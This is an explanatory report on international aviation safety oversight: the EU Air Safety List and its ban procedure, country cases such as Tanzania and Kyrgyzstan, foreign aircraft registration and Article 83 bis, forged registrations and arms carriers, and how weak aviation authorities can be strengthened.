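The United States also approves foreign airlines individually. Each airline needs permission from the Department of Transportation and operations specifications, which the FAA issues under 14 CFR Part 129. However, the FAA relies mainly on its rating of the airline's home country to judge how well that country supervises the airline.

EASA's method gives a good airline from a country with a weak authority a better chance of entering the market than the FAA's does, because the airline can present its own evidence instead of being shut out by its country's Category 2 rating. But EASA has to assess and monitor each airline separately, while the FAA needs only one assessment per country.

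## Banning airlines: the EU Air Safety List

EASA can refuse or suspend an airline's authorisation. The European Commission also publishes the EU Air Safety List, which names the airlines that may not enter EU airspace, or may enter it only with certain aircraft. The Commission published its first list in March 2006. Before that, each European country decided for itself which airlines to bar, and two cases had shown that this protected passengers poorly.

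### Why separate national bans failed

On 3 January 2004, a Boeing 737 of the Egyptian charter company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh. All 148 people on board died, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had banned the airline in 2002 over safety faults, but France had continued to admit it. Those faults did not necessarily cause the crash, but French passengers would have wanted to know about the ban, and Europe had no public list of banned airlines where they could have found it.

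In May 2005 the Netherlands barred the Turkish airline Onur Air on safety grounds. Germany, France and Switzerland followed, while other EU countries still let it land. Travellers couldn't tell whether the Dutch were too cautious or their neighbours too lax. An airline can also easily get around a ban in one small country by landing across the border and bussing its passengers in.

The EU responded in December 2005 with Regulation 2111/2005, which created a single list that binds all member states. The regulation also requires ticket sellers to tell passengers which airline will operate their flight, since this is often unclear with codeshares and wet leases. The list doesn't bind Britain, which has left the EU, but British officials can read it along with the Commission's reasons.

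### From evidence to decision

Member states and EASA must send the Commission any information relevant to the list. Other governments and international organisations also contribute. The evidence includes ramp inspection results, EASA's assessments of individual airlines and ICAO's audits. Experts from the Commission, EASA and the member states can also visit a country's aviation authority and a sample of its airlines.

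The Commission then uses the common criteria in the regulation's annex to consider whether there is verified evidence of serious safety deficiencies at the airline, whether the airline can and will correct them, and whether its home authority can and will make it do so. The criteria set no accident rate or score that separates safe airlines from unsafe ones, so the decision depends on judgement. An airline can be banned without a bad accident record. Dagens PS's *Världens mest osäkra flygbolag* (2026) found that of the six airlines now under individual bans, only Iran Aseman Airlines had had a fatal accident since 2016.

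Before deciding, the Commission informs the airline of the essential facts, either directly or through the authority that oversees it. The airline may consult the relevant documents, reply in writing and present its case in person at a hearing before the Commission and the EU Air Safety Committee, which consists of aviation safety experts from all member states. Notice of the hearing can be fairly short, as in 2025, when the Commission wrote to Tanzania's authority on 14 April about a hearing on 13 May.

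After the Committee gives its opinion, the Commission adopts a regulation that replaces the old list. The opinion on the June 2026 update was unanimous, according to *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, a Commission press release copied on Kurzy.cz. A new list takes effect the day after publication and applies directly in every member state, so national officials have no discretion to admit a banned airline.

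Because this procedure takes months, the regulation also allows emergency bans. A member state can immediately ban an airline from its own territory when an unforeseen safety problem arises. If a serious risk remains, the Commission can provisionally ban the airline across the EU, but must bring the matter to the Committee within ten working days.

The Commission must check at least every three months whether the list needs changing. It has published 48 updates in 20 years, and the recent ones came out in June and December. A banned country's aviation authority can ask for a hearing, as Armenia's did in 2025, but it must then prove that it has improved.

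The Commission gives its reasons for changing the list, often at length, in the regulation that makes the change. These regulations are detailed enough to mention missing training courses and questions that officials could not answer at the hearing. By contrast, when the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, it did not name the areas in which the country had failed. The extra detail makes the EU list more useful than the FAA's to other governments, which may want to know whether a fault concerns the airlines that fly to them.

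### Four kinds of entry

The list has bans in Annex A and restrictions in Annex B. The examples come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025) and were still on the list after the June 2026 update.

| Entry | Who may not fly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on one airline (Annex A) | The named airline | Air Zimbabwe |
| Ban on a whole country (Annex A) | Every airline that the country's authority certifies | Tanzania |
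| Ban on a whole country with exemptions (Annex A) | Every airline except those exempted | Angola, except TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo |
| Restriction (Annex B) | The airline, when it uses certain aircraft | Iran Air, with its Fokker 100s and Boeing 747s |

Restrictions can apply to certain aircraft types, as with Iran Air, or to almost all of an airline's fleet. North Korea's Air Koryo, for example, may use only two aircraft in the EU, both Tupolev Tu-204s listed by registration.

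A country-wide ban also covers airlines that the list doesn't name, including any that the country's authority certifies later. The entries for Liberia and Sierra Leone name no airlines. If the ban covered only named airlines, the owners of a banned airline could set up a new company under the same weak authority and start again.

The Commission banned the Angolan airline TAAG in July 2007. In November 2008 it extended the ban to every airline certified in Angola. It moved TAAG to Annex B, which lists airlines allowed to operate under restrictions, in July 2009. In April 2019 it lifted the remaining restrictions on TAAG and exempted Heli Malongo from the ban. Angola's other airlines have been banned for 18 years.

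Bans apply to flights over the EU as well as to and from it. However, a listed airline may still use its traffic rights, the permission to carry paying passengers or cargo on a route, by wet-leasing an aircraft, with its crew, from an airline that isn't banned. Air Tanzania, for example, could sell tickets to Paris and pay such an airline to fly the passengers there. As under the FAA's Category 2, this exception makes sense because another country's authority supervises the flight.

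### Tanzania: from one airline to all of them

In December 2024 the European Commission banned Air Tanzania because of safety concerns that EASA had identified (European Commission, *EU updates Air Safety List*, 2024). A European team visited the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority (TCAA) that same week, from 9 to 13 December. Six months later the Commission banned all of Tanzania's airlines, giving its reasons in a 2025 regulation.

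The team found too few qualified and experienced staff in licensing, flight operations and airworthiness, and no strategy for recruiting and keeping them. The TCAA did not certify airlines rigorously enough, and it planned and carried out its later checks poorly. It had also issued certificates of airworthiness without enough assurance that the aircraft met the requirements. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention generally obliges other countries to recognise these certificates.

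The experts also visited two airlines, Precision Air and Coastal Air. Precision Air's maintenance was satisfactory overall, but its pilot training had significant gaps. It lacked a course on preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft pitches or rolls far beyond its normal range. Flight data showed that its crews repeatedly deviated from standard procedures. At Coastal Air, data entry errors had produced wrong maintenance intervals. The Commission concluded that the TCAA should have caught many of Coastal Air's faults when it certified the airline or inspected it later.

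The TCAA accepted the team's report and drew up a plan of corrections, which it discussed with the Europeans on 30 April 2025. The plan's weakest part was the calculation of how many flight operations inspectors the authority needed, which was based on unrealistic hours for tasks such as preparing inspections and following up on faults.

A mistake in those hours can greatly change the number of inspectors an authority needs. Suppose an authority supervises 30 airlines and each inspector has 1,000 working hours a year for them. If each airline needs 100 hours, three inspectors are enough. If each needs 250 hours, the authority needs seven or eight. The TCAA's revised figures looked more realistic, but did not properly account for the time it takes to train new inspectors.

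At the hearing on 13 May, the TCAA gave what the European Commission called a "well-structured" presentation of its progress, but the Committee considered the number of problems the authority claimed to have closed "highly unrealistic". The TCAA had presented its staff shortage as resolved based only on recruitment plans and timelines, although the inspectors had not been trained. It also could not clearly show that it had finished revising its procedure for certificates of airworthiness, or clearly explain the risk profiles that were supposed to guide its inspections. No Tanzanian airline took part in the hearing.

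The Commission acknowledged that Tanzania had committed money and people to the reforms, but concluded that the TCAA could not ensure lasting compliance with international standards. It adopted the country-wide ban on 3 June. ICAO likewise does not raise a state's score for a plan alone. The European procedure adds a live examination, which let the Committee test the TCAA's written answers.

The Commission banned all of Suriname's airlines in the same regulation, but the country's authority had a different weakness. It had found many of the serious faults that a European team saw at three airlines in February 2025. It had reported some of them repeatedly over the years, but the airlines did not correct them and continued to fly without restrictions. The country's aviation act had not changed since 2002, and inspectors still lacked the legal power to enter facilities and see documents, a problem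 ICAO had pointed out in 2009. At the hearing, the authority could show no credible measures to enforce its findings. Blue Wing Airlines, under an individual ban since 2010, sent a commercial representative and a legal adviser, who could not answer the Committee's questions about its safety problems.

### Kyrgyzstan: removal after twenty years

In October 2006, the Commission banned all airlines certified in Kyrgyzstan. A European mission had visited the country a month earlier and found that the Kyrgyz aviation authority could not adequately apply and enforce safety standards. Most of the airlines the mission inspected also had their principal place of business outside Kyrgyzstan.

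The ban on Kyrgyzstan's airlines lasted nearly 20 years, but most of the documented progress came in the last three years. Kyrgyzstan and the Commission renewed contact in 2023, and the Commission then launched a technical assistance programme, which EASA carried out. By June 2025, EASA had held one remote session and sent one mission to the country.

The mission included a practice assessment that simulated the official European visit. AKIpress' *European Commission to consider removal of air carriers of Kyrgyzstan* (2025) quotes a Kyrgyz official calling the preliminary audit the first in 19 years. The practice assessment found that the authority's structure suited its size, but that it needed to work more effectively. Kyrgyz law lacked several ICAO standards, and it was not clear enough who had to investigate serious incidents. The authority could correct these faults before an official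 visit, where they would have counted against it.

By October 2025 parliament had adopted a new aviation code, and the authority reported that it had doubled its staff in operations, licensing and airworthiness. It had also tested its new checklists on four airlines. The Commission praised this progress but said that before an official visit, the new law had to be in force, the authority had to recertify all airlines under it, and the number of airlines had to be in proportion to the authority's capacity to supervise them.

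Under the last condition, the authority reassessed every airline between December 2025 and February 2026, and the number of active AOCs fell from 21 to eight, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026). ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) put the number at seven, after five recent suspensions. With twice the staff and eight airlines instead of 21, the authority would have about five times as many inspectors per airline. This is a rough estimate, because airlines differ in size and new inspectors need training.

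The official visit took place from 23 to 27 March 2026 and produced 23 observations and 12 recommendations. By the Committee's meeting in May, Kyrgyzstan had closed 19 of the observations and seven of the recommendations. Inspectors' recurrent training and document control were still inconsistent. The Commission nevertheless removed the whole country from the list in June, so a country can leave the list without correcting every fault.

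Closing many observations doesn't guarantee removal from the list either. Armenia's airlines stayed on it after the country's authority told the Committee in November 2025 that it had closed 31 of 58 observations and that the rest were procedural. The European Commission could not confirm the 31 closures because the authority had relied on its own interpretation, without evidence that the problems were fixed. The authority's inspectors had completed checklists without assessing key requirements, and had used an aeroplane checklist to certify a helicopter operator.

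Kyrgyzstan's withdrawal of airline certificates is more convincing evidence of improvement than its new laws, because a weak authority will find it harder to shut down airlines than to copy a law. But the improvement could fade if the industry grows faster than the authority. Kyrgyzstan must report before each Committee meeting, and member states should give priority to inspecting its aircraft. Its airlines still need TCO authorisation and suitable aircraft. A state-owned carrier plans to fly to Germany with two Airbus A321s due in March 2027.

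### The list after the 48th update

After the June 2026 update, 154 airlines were banned. The table combines the Commission's totals with the names on its December 2025 list, except Kyrgyzstan.

| Country or group | Named airlines |
|---|---|
| Tanzania | 34 |
| Nepal | 20 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 13 |
| Sudan | 12 |
| Libya | 10 |
| Armenia | 9 |
| Suriname | 8 |
| Angola | 7 |
| Congo (Brazzaville) | 5 |
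| Afghanistan, Equatorial Guinea and Eritrea | 2 each |
| Djibouti and São Tomé and Príncipe | 1 each |
| Liberia and Sierra Leone | none |
| **All 16 countries under country-wide bans** | **126** |
| Russian airlines | 22 |
| Airlines under individual bans | 6 |
| **Total** | **154** |

The six individual bans apply to Air Express Algeria, Air Zimbabwe, Avior Airlines of Venezuela, Iran Aseman Airlines, Iraqi Airways and Fly Baghdad. The Russian airlines are on the list because Russia re-registered leased foreign aircraft that now lack valid certificates of airworthiness.

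The number of airlines on the list is a poor measure of how many dangerous airlines there are. Tanzania's 34 include several balloon operators and a skydiving company, which are unlikely to seek to fly to the EU. *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (Delpero, 2026) explains that airlines that don't serve the EU can be listed as a warning to travellers. In 2025 the bans on Tanzania and Suriname alone raised the total from 129 to 169. It fell to 154 when Kyrgyzstan's 16 airlines were removed and Air Express Algeria was added.

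Some reports in November 2026 suggested that the list had just been updated. *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (KT Press, 2026), for example, said the Commission had renewed it that month, but gave the June figures. *European Union bans 89 African airlines, names countries affected* (Enengedi) still called the 48th update the latest. If the Commission keeps to its recent timetable, the next update is due in December 2026.

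### Sound airlines under a blanket ban

One objection to country-wide bans is that they punish good airlines for their government's failures. The European team visited only two of Tanzania's 34 listed airlines before the Commission banned them all. Eze (2026) notes in *European Union Maintains Aviation Safety Restrictions on 12 African Countries* that such a ban does not mean every airline has failed an inspection. The suspension of Pakistan International Airlines showed that an airline can't fix the failings of its national aviation authority.

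Nepal's airlines have been on the list since 2013, and their government hopes to get them off it by mid-January 2027. In October 2026 that goal was in doubt because two bills to split the aviation authority were stuck in parliament. A Nepalese airline's access to Europe therefore depends partly on when parliament votes, however safely the airline operates.

The European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* states that all of a country's airlines can go on the list if its authority proves unable to meet its international oversight obligations. The authority's failure is itself the reason for the ban, because an airline that looks sound during a visit may deteriorate afterwards, and a weak authority may not notice or may fail to act. The findings in Tanzania and Suriname support this argument, since all the sampled airlines had significant faults that their authorities had missed or failed to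 get corrected.

The Commission also says the list has a preventive effect, because countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off it. A country-wide ban gives every airline in the country a reason to lobby for a better authority, even those that would otherwise have no interest in one. But the pressure doesn't always work. Suriname had an airline on the list for 15 years without fixing the legal problems that ICAO had found in 2009.

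The Commission's answer is weaker because EASA already assesses every foreign airline that applies to fly commercially to the EU, so it could in principle approve the good ones from a country with a weak authority. Surinam Airways had an EASA authorisation, but the Commission still banned it along with Suriname's other airlines. It was not clear that the airline was sound, though, because an EASA audit in February 2025 had found faults that the Surinamese authority should have noticed.

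Angola's exemptions show that the Commission can judge airlines separately from their national authority, but that doing so takes a lot of work. EASA has monitored TAAG more closely since 2024. In 2025 the Commission formally wrote to the Angolan authority four times to ask about its oversight, including the state of its AOCs. According to the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1317 de la Comisión* (2026), the answers were still incomplete when the two sides met in March 2026. The Commission has said it may have to reconsider the exemptions it granted in 2019.

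A blanket ban is therefore a reasonable starting point when an authority can't vouch for any of its airlines, but it is too hard for a good airline to get an exemption. Only one of the 16 countries has any. The Commission could let airlines apply for an exemption if they paid for a full EASA audit and regular follow-up visits. EASA would then do part of the home authority's job for as long as the exemption lasted, so this could work for a few airlines with regular flights to Europe, but hardly for all 126.

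## Aircraft and airlines registered where oversight is weak

An airline that wants to escape a country-wide ban can seek an operating certificate in another country and move its aircraft to another register. But many aircraft are registered abroad for ordinary commercial reasons, and officials in London have to distinguish these from aircraft whose operators are avoiding inspectors.

### Four practices behind a foreign registration

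The term "flag of convenience" comes from shipping, where it describes a vessel that sails under the flag of a country other than its owner's. In aviation, people use it for several practices and often confuse these with forged registrations.

| Practice | Who is responsible on paper | Who can in fact inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an aircraft abroad for tax or finance, under a competent authority | The state of registry for airworthiness, the state of the operator for flights | Both, if the state of registry sends inspectors or hands over its duties |
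| Registering an aircraft where nobody checks | The same two states | Usually only the airline's home authority, which didn't issue the certificate of airworthiness |
| Obtaining an air operator certificate (AOC) in a country where the airline isn't really based | The country that issued the AOC | The authorities where the airline actually works, although they never certified it |
| Forging a registration | No state, because none registered the aircraft | Any country where the aircraft lands |

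In its 2005 study of liberalisation, ICAO concluded that registering abroad for fiscal reasons need not be a serious problem if the countries involved arranged proper oversight, but it considered registering abroad to avoid oversight a major safety problem.

Leasing companies have registered many airliners in Bermuda, a British overseas territory, for use by airlines elsewhere. This protects the owner, because Bermuda removes an aircraft from its register only at the owner's request. The arrangement doesn't by itself make the aircraft less safe.

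The third practice concerns the airline's certificate, and the aircraft themselves may be on a well-run register. ICAO described applicants for an AOC that had only a "corporate skeleton" in the country, while foreign companies supplied the aircraft, the crews and most of the work. Inspectors would find little to inspect at such an airline's head office. CASA's *Article 83 bis agreement* (2024), guidance from Australia's aviation regulator, defines the state of the operator as the one where the principal place of business is "located and registered". A company with only a registered address there would not meet the requirement to be located there.

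### How Article 83 *bis* moves the duties

If a Costa Rican airline flies a Canadian-registered aircraft, Canada is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, but its inspectors would have to travel to San José to see it. Costa Rican inspectors could see it any day. Article 83 *bis* of the Chicago Convention lets the two governments agree to transfer that responsibility to Costa Rica. ICAO's Assembly approved the article in 1980, and it took effect in 1997. Vaugeois (2026), in *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements*, counted 182 parties to the article, 50 of them African.

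The article applies when an airline operates an aircraft from another country's register under a lease, charter or exchange. Canada could hand over to Costa Rica all or some of its duties under four articles of the Convention, which cover the rules of the air, radio licences, certificates of airworthiness and crew licences. The aircraft would stay on the Canadian register, but Canada would no longer be responsible for the duties it handed over. Costa Rica could not pass those duties to anyone else without Canada's agreement.

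Britain does not have to respect the transfer until the two governments have registered their agreement with ICAO and ICAO has made it public, or one of them has told Britain directly. The aircraft must also carry a certified copy of a summary of the agreement, so an inspector can see which authority is now responsible for which duties. ICAO runs a public database of these and other aviation agreements, which anyone can search by aircraft. The other government must approve an entry before it receives a registration number, which makes it harder to register a false one.

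The database had more than 5,500 registrations by February 2026, according to Vaugeois, but that figure also includes air services agreements and other treaties, so it doesn't show how many leased aircraft are covered by Article 83 *bis* agreements. In March 2005, ICAO knew of only 114 of these agreements, between 34 states, and many leased aircraft still had their oversight split between two countries.

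BCAA's *83 bis* (2025), a brochure from Bermuda's aviation authority, promotes these agreements as "the safer, simpler, smarter way to fly" and promises that they cost companies nothing. They are safer only if the authority that receives the duties can carry them out. If Canada transferred the aircraft to an authority with hardly any trained inspectors, the aircraft would have a closer but less capable supervisor. ICAO's guidance therefore calls for the state of registry to assess the other authority before signing and monitor it afterwards. Expecting continued monitoring may be optimistic, because a state that has transferred its responsibility has less reason to keep checking.

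### What fails when there is no agreement

Without an agreement, Canada remains responsible for an aircraft that may never return to Canada, and for the licences of pilots whom Costa Rica trained and tests. An airline that leases aircraft from five registers must meet five authorities' airworthiness rules, and none of those authorities sees the whole fleet.

A conscientious state of registry can still oversee an aircraft operated abroad by sending inspectors there, at some expense. If the state of registry doesn't inspect, the airline's home authority may notice that the aircraft is in poor condition, but it can't withdraw a certificate of airworthiness that another state issued. It can act against the airline's air operator certificate, if it is willing to.

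In principle, Article 83 *bis* would help most here, by moving oversight duties from a lax register to a competent authority near the aircraft. But these transfers are voluntary, and an operator that chose the register to avoid inspection is unlikely to ask for one.

### Kyrgyz certificates and offices in the Gulf

Kyrgyzstan was the clearest case of a country certifying airlines based elsewhere. The European experts whose visit led to the 2006 ban found that most of the airlines they inspected were based outside the country, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1543/2006* (2006) cites this as a breach of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention.

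Phoenix Aviation, a cargo company with a Kyrgyz air operator certificate, had its principal place of business in the United Arab Emirates. Inspectors from Bishkek would have had to fly to the Gulf to examine its management. Emirati inspectors were nearby, but they had not issued the certificate and could not withdraw it. Reem Air, another Kyrgyz cargo airline, most often used Gomel airport in Belarus.

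An Article 83 *bis* agreement transfers duties to the state where the operator has its principal place of business. For Phoenix that was the Emirates, not Kyrgyzstan, so such an agreement would not have fixed this arrangement.

An airline's move to another aviation authority can also be a good sign. African International Airways gave up its air operator certificate from Swaziland, whose airlines the EU had banned, and obtained one from South Africa. The EU then removed the airline from its ban list, subject to ramp inspections. Officials should therefore ask whether an airline has moved to a stricter or laxer authority.

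### Russia's second registration

Russia's re-registration of foreign-owned aircraft in 2022 doesn't fit any of the four practices. The airlines were based in Russia, and the Russian government itself entered the aircraft in its register. But the aircraft were already on other registers, and the Chicago Convention allows only one valid registration at a time.

After its invasion of Ukraine led to Western sanctions, Russia moved aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies to its own register. AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* put the number at about 450, most of them from Bermuda's register, while HSToday reported close to 500. Russia asked Bermuda to deregister the aircraft, but Bermuda refused because only the owners could make that request. AVweb suggested that Russia wanted them deregistered because China had banned aircraft with double registrations.

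The ICAO Council called on Russia to stop dual registration of aircraft immediately, warning that it cast doubt on the international validity of the aircraft's certificates of airworthiness. According to AIN's *ICAO Calls on Russia to Cease Dual Aircraft Registration* (2022), the Council also asked ICAO's secretary general to report any continuing violations to all member states, and referred the matter to the Assembly. Rus Tourism News reported that a restricted ICAO bulletin dated 15 June described a significant and unresolved safety problem in Russia. An ICAO spokesman confirmed the bulletin was genuine, but Russian aviation officials dismissed the concerns.

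ICAO could not ground the aircraft, so other governments had to keep them out, as the EU did by banning the airlines that used them.

Russian inspectors can examine the aircraft, but other countries have no duty to recognise a certificate that rests on an invalid registration. Bermuda's registration still stands for aircraft that it never released, but its inspectors can't reach them and so can hardly vouch for their condition. A destination country therefore can't rely on either authority, even if Russian mechanics maintain the aircraft well.

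### Aircraft that were never on the register

A forged registration gives even less assurance of oversight. San Marino's civil aviation authority warned ICAO about two MD-83 airliners flying as T7-AKR and T7-FRI in a letter titled *Safety Critical Information*, apparently written in 2025. T7 is San Marino's registration prefix, but neither aircraft had ever been on its register. The authority identified them by their manufacturer's serial numbers and followed their movements on public flight-tracking websites.

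San Marino had never issued them certificates, so it had none to withdraw. It could only warn others and leave it to the countries where the aircraft landed to stop them.

Arms smugglers have also long used forgery. *Stemming destabilizing arms transfers*, a 2008 study by Griffiths and Bromley, cites UN investigators' reports as evidence of false registrations, single aircraft entered on several registers, and militia groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that issued invalid or fake air operator certificates. The aim was often to hide an aircraft's history so that nobody could trace a delivery back to the owner.

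### Arms carriers and the EU bans

The best evidence on how bans affect such operators comes from the same two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Griffiths and Bromley (2009), in *Air Transport and Destabilizing Commodity Flows*, listed the air cargo carriers that UN bodies and other organisations had named in reports related to arms trafficking, then checked which of them the EU had barred, or targeted through inspection missions to their home countries, between March 2006 and June 2008.

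| Group | Carriers |
|---|---|
| Named in reports related to arms trafficking, 1998–2008 | 186 |
| Of these, barred or targeted by the EU | 80 |
| Of the 80, lost their AOC or went out of business | 53 |
| Had their operations restricted | 4 |
| Continued without either | 23 |

Only four of the last 23 airlines expanded their fleets after the EU acted. The other 19 fleets shrank or stayed the same size. At least two of the four airlines that expanded had state support, including North Korea's Air Koryo.

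The EU was looking for unsafe airlines, and some of them also trafficked arms. Carriers that smuggle arms tend to falsify flight plans and load munitions without the required permission, so they need an authority that won't check them closely. Griffiths and Bromley stress that being named in a report doesn't prove that a carrier broke the law.

Of 14 aircraft operators on a UN asset-freeze list for Liberia, only three stopped operating when the freezes began or as a result of them. EU bans and inspection missions led to the formal removal of an air operator certificate in at least ten times as many cases as any UN asset freeze or American sanctions listing. A likely reason is that governments wanted to protect their larger airlines' access to Europe, and would rather give up a dubious cargo carrier than risk a ban on the whole country.

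The 53 closures overstate the effect, however, because up to 15 of the carriers may have stopped flying before the EU named them. If all 15 were among the 53, 38 of the remaining 65 carriers closed, or 58 per cent instead of 66. Cancelling a dormant certificate still has some value. An EU official told the researchers that an aircraft could probably get permission to fly by using the code of a defunct airline still on ICAO's list.

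The study also lacks a comparison group, since it gives no closure rate for the other 106 carriers, which the EU had neither barred nor targeted. Small cargo airlines often fail, so some of the 53 would have closed anyway. The ban is a more convincing explanation in individual cases, such as Phoenix and Reem Air, where the Kyrgyz authority told the Commission that it had withdrawn each airline's AOC within a year of its ban.

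Even when an airline really closes, its aircraft may stay in service. Most of Reem Air's aircraft went to Gomel Avia in Belarus, and some of Phoenix's staff later ran a passenger charter business in the United Arab Emirates.

### Six checks, in order

An official who doubts a foreign aircraft's papers can start with checks that need only one message and may resolve the doubt, and do the slower checks last.

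1. Registration. The official asks the state of registry whether it lists the aircraft, and compares the manufacturer's serial number as well as the mark. The mark changes when an aircraft changes registers, but the serial number doesn't. This check would expose San Marino's two false registrations at once. If an earlier register still lists the aircraft, it would also reveal a double registration like Russia's.

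2. AOC. The issuing authority should confirm that the certificate is current and covers this aircraft. The airline's name isn't enough. In 2006 the Cypriot airline Helios Airways became A Jet Aviation through a change of name on the same AOC. After the Moldovan cargo carrier Aerocom lost its AOC in 2004, its aircraft moved to the certificate of another Moldovan company, Jet Line International.

3. Principal place of business. The official finds out where the managers work, where mechanics maintain the aircraft and where it spends most of its time. Flight records can help, as they did with Reem Air. If the answers point to a country other than the one that issued the AOC, the official should ask when the issuing authority last visited the airline there.

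4. Lease. The contract should show who supplies the crew and therefore whose AOC the flight needs. If the aircraft comes from a foreign register, the official looks for the Article 83 *bis* summary on board and compares it with ICAO's database. If there isn't one, the state of registry should be able to say when it last inspected the aircraft.

5. Insurer. UN investigators found arms carriers that flew without a certified insurance policy. The official should contact the insurer directly, because a certificate of insurance is as easy to forge as any other document, and ask whether the policy covers this operator, aircraft and route. A valid policy is weak evidence of safety, but a missing one is a good reason to stop.

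6. Ownership. The last check is whether the people behind the airline also ran one that another country banned. States must supply ownership details on request under Article 21 of the Chicago Convention, but ICAO's *Implementation of Article 21* records that when ICAO's lawyers took up the question of how well states do this, they gave it only eighth priority. The registered owner may also be a bank or leasing company that has no part in running the airline.

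No single answer in checks 3 to 6 proves that an aircraft is unsafe. A Bermudian registration, a foreign owner and a recent change of air operator certificate can each have an innocent explanation, so the official should look for a pattern, such as repeated moves to authorities that inspect less.

### Do bans close the loophole?

A country-wide ban covers new airlines overseen by the same authority. In October 2006 the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the European Commission that it had withdrawn 19 air operator certificates and issued eight new ones. The Commission immediately added all eight new airlines to the ban list, without having to find fault with each.

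The Commission can also ban airlines from different countries that share a fleet, if it knows they are connected. In the same regulation, it banned Uganda's Dairo Air Services and DAS Air Cargo, a Kenyan subsidiary that flew the same aircraft. Both airlines later closed.

The EU has often acted much more slowly. In March 2006 it banned the Kazakh cargo carrier GST Aero because Italian inspectors had found serious faults. That December GST Aero's aircraft moved to East Wing Aviation, a Russian carrier. In May 2007 UN investigators saw one of them in Chad, still in GST Aero's markings, and believed it was unloading arms and ammunition. The EU did not ban East Wing until April 2009. Another cargo carrier, British Gulf International, moved from Kyrgyzstan's register to that of São Tomé and Príncipe after the ban on Kyrgyz airlines. São Tomé's airlines are now banned too.

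Such moves are less useful for reaching Europe today, because an airline with a new air operator certificate also needs EASA's authorisation to enter the market. The SIPRI research covers the years before this requirement.

Outside Europe, an operator with a new AOC may face no comparable check, and a European ban can push it towards countries that are less able to inspect it. In 2007 Harold Demuren, then head of Nigeria's aviation authority, called aircraft and operators that switch nationality to avoid oversight "the biggest problem in African aviation". He said they were responsible for around half of all aircraft accidents, according to a newspaper report that Griffiths and Bromley cite. He was well placed to see where such operators went, but the figure was one regulator's estimate.

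The EU could make switching harder by publishing the serial numbers of the aircraft that banned airlines fly, and updating the list when aircraft change hands. Authorities in Africa and elsewhere could then recognise an aircraft under its new registration mark. Listing would be unfair to a buyer who had properly repaired an old aircraft, so an entry would have to lapse once a competent authority had inspected the aircraft under its new operator.

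## Strengthening a weak authority and sharing inspectors across countries

Banning an airline from Europe doesn't add inspectors to its home authority, so ICAO, richer governments and the airline industry also try to strengthen weak authorities, and many countries pool some oversight work with their neighbours. The results have been uneven, partly because outsiders are more willing to pay for training than for salaries.

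### What a weak authority lacks

The aviation authority of Suriname, whose airlines the EU banned in 2025, had several weaknesses. Its inspectors had no legal power to enter airlines' premises, and their manuals and checklists were outdated because the authority had not revised them when the country updated most of its regulations in 2023. The European Commission also found that the authority had no method for working out how many staff it needed and no budget for recurrent training. The authority closed some faults without looking for their causes and left others open for too long. The Commission considered two problems fundamental: the authority had no funding it could count on every year, and it didn't enforce its own findings.

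Giving an authority new legal powers costs little, but it takes parliamentary time. In April 2025 Iraq still had not adopted its revised aviation law, and it agreed with the Commission that a European visit planned for that September would be premature.

The best candidates for inspector jobs are often experienced pilots and maintenance engineers, whom airlines also want to hire. An authority that can offer only ordinary civil service pay may spend years training an inspector and then lose them to an airline.

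An authority also needs some independence from ministers and the national airline. If the same minister is responsible for both the authority and the airline, grounding the airline's aircraft costs that minister money and causes embarrassment. Belize is trying to avoid such conflicts by setting up an independent regulator with a new legal framework. According to Halldale's *Belize Begins Major Aviation Regulatory Overhaul* (2026), two consultancies are helping it, one of them CAAi, the international arm of the British aviation authority. Legal independence won't protect the regulator much, though, if a minister can still cut its budget after an unwelcome decision.

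### How many inspectors a small country needs

An invented country with 12 airlines and 60 aircraft shows how an authority can calculate its staffing needs. All the figures are assumptions, and a real authority would have to measure its own.

| Task | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising flight operations | 12 airlines × 300 hours | 3,600 |
| Supervising airlines' maintenance | 12 airlines × 200 hours | 2,400 |
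| Inspecting aircraft and renewing their certificates | 60 aircraft × 30 hours | 1,800 |
| Certifying new airlines | 2 applications × 600 hours | 1,200 |
| Enforcement, rules and manuals | | 1,000 |
| Total | | 10,000 |

A full-time inspector is paid for 2,080 hours a year. Leave and public holidays take up 320 of these hours, the inspector's own training 160, and travel, meetings and administration 600. That leaves 1,000 productive hours, so the authority needs ten inspectors.

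Suppose an authority has four qualified inspectors and loses one at the end of each year. It hires six recruits in the first year, three in the second and one a year after that. Each recruit needs two years of training before inspecting alone, which takes up 200 hours of a qualified inspector's time each year.

| Year | Qualified inspectors | Trainees | Hours left for oversight | Share of the 10,000 needed |
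|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2,800 | 28% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1,200 | 12% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7,200 | 72% |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 9,600 | 96% |

In this example, it takes three years to reach ten qualified inspectors, and oversight declines before it improves. In practice, the decline would be smaller because trainees can do some useful work under supervision. But the example shows why the EU's experts refused to accept recruitment plans as a solution to Tanzania's staff shortage, and why borrowed inspectors would be most valuable in the first two years. The country could also reduce the workload by withdrawing certificates from airlines it can't supervise, as Kyrgyzstan did.

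Sharing inspectors can also save money permanently. Suppose six small neighbouring countries each need 400 hours a year from a helicopter specialist. If each hires its own, they pay for six posts and use 40 per cent of each. If they share, three specialists can cover the combined 2,400 hours. A large country that can keep its own specialist busy gains much less from sharing.

### Who helps, and who pays

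ICAO helps states meet its standards under a commitment it calls No Country Left Behind. Most of the work happens in regional programmes, such as the AFI Plan for Africa and a multi-regional assistance programme run from ICAO's office for North America, Central America and the Caribbean. ICAO's *Summary of Discussions* (2026) reports that at a meeting of that programme in June 2026, the office's director invited members to use it "more effectively and efficiently". The invitation suggests that they were not getting its full benefit.

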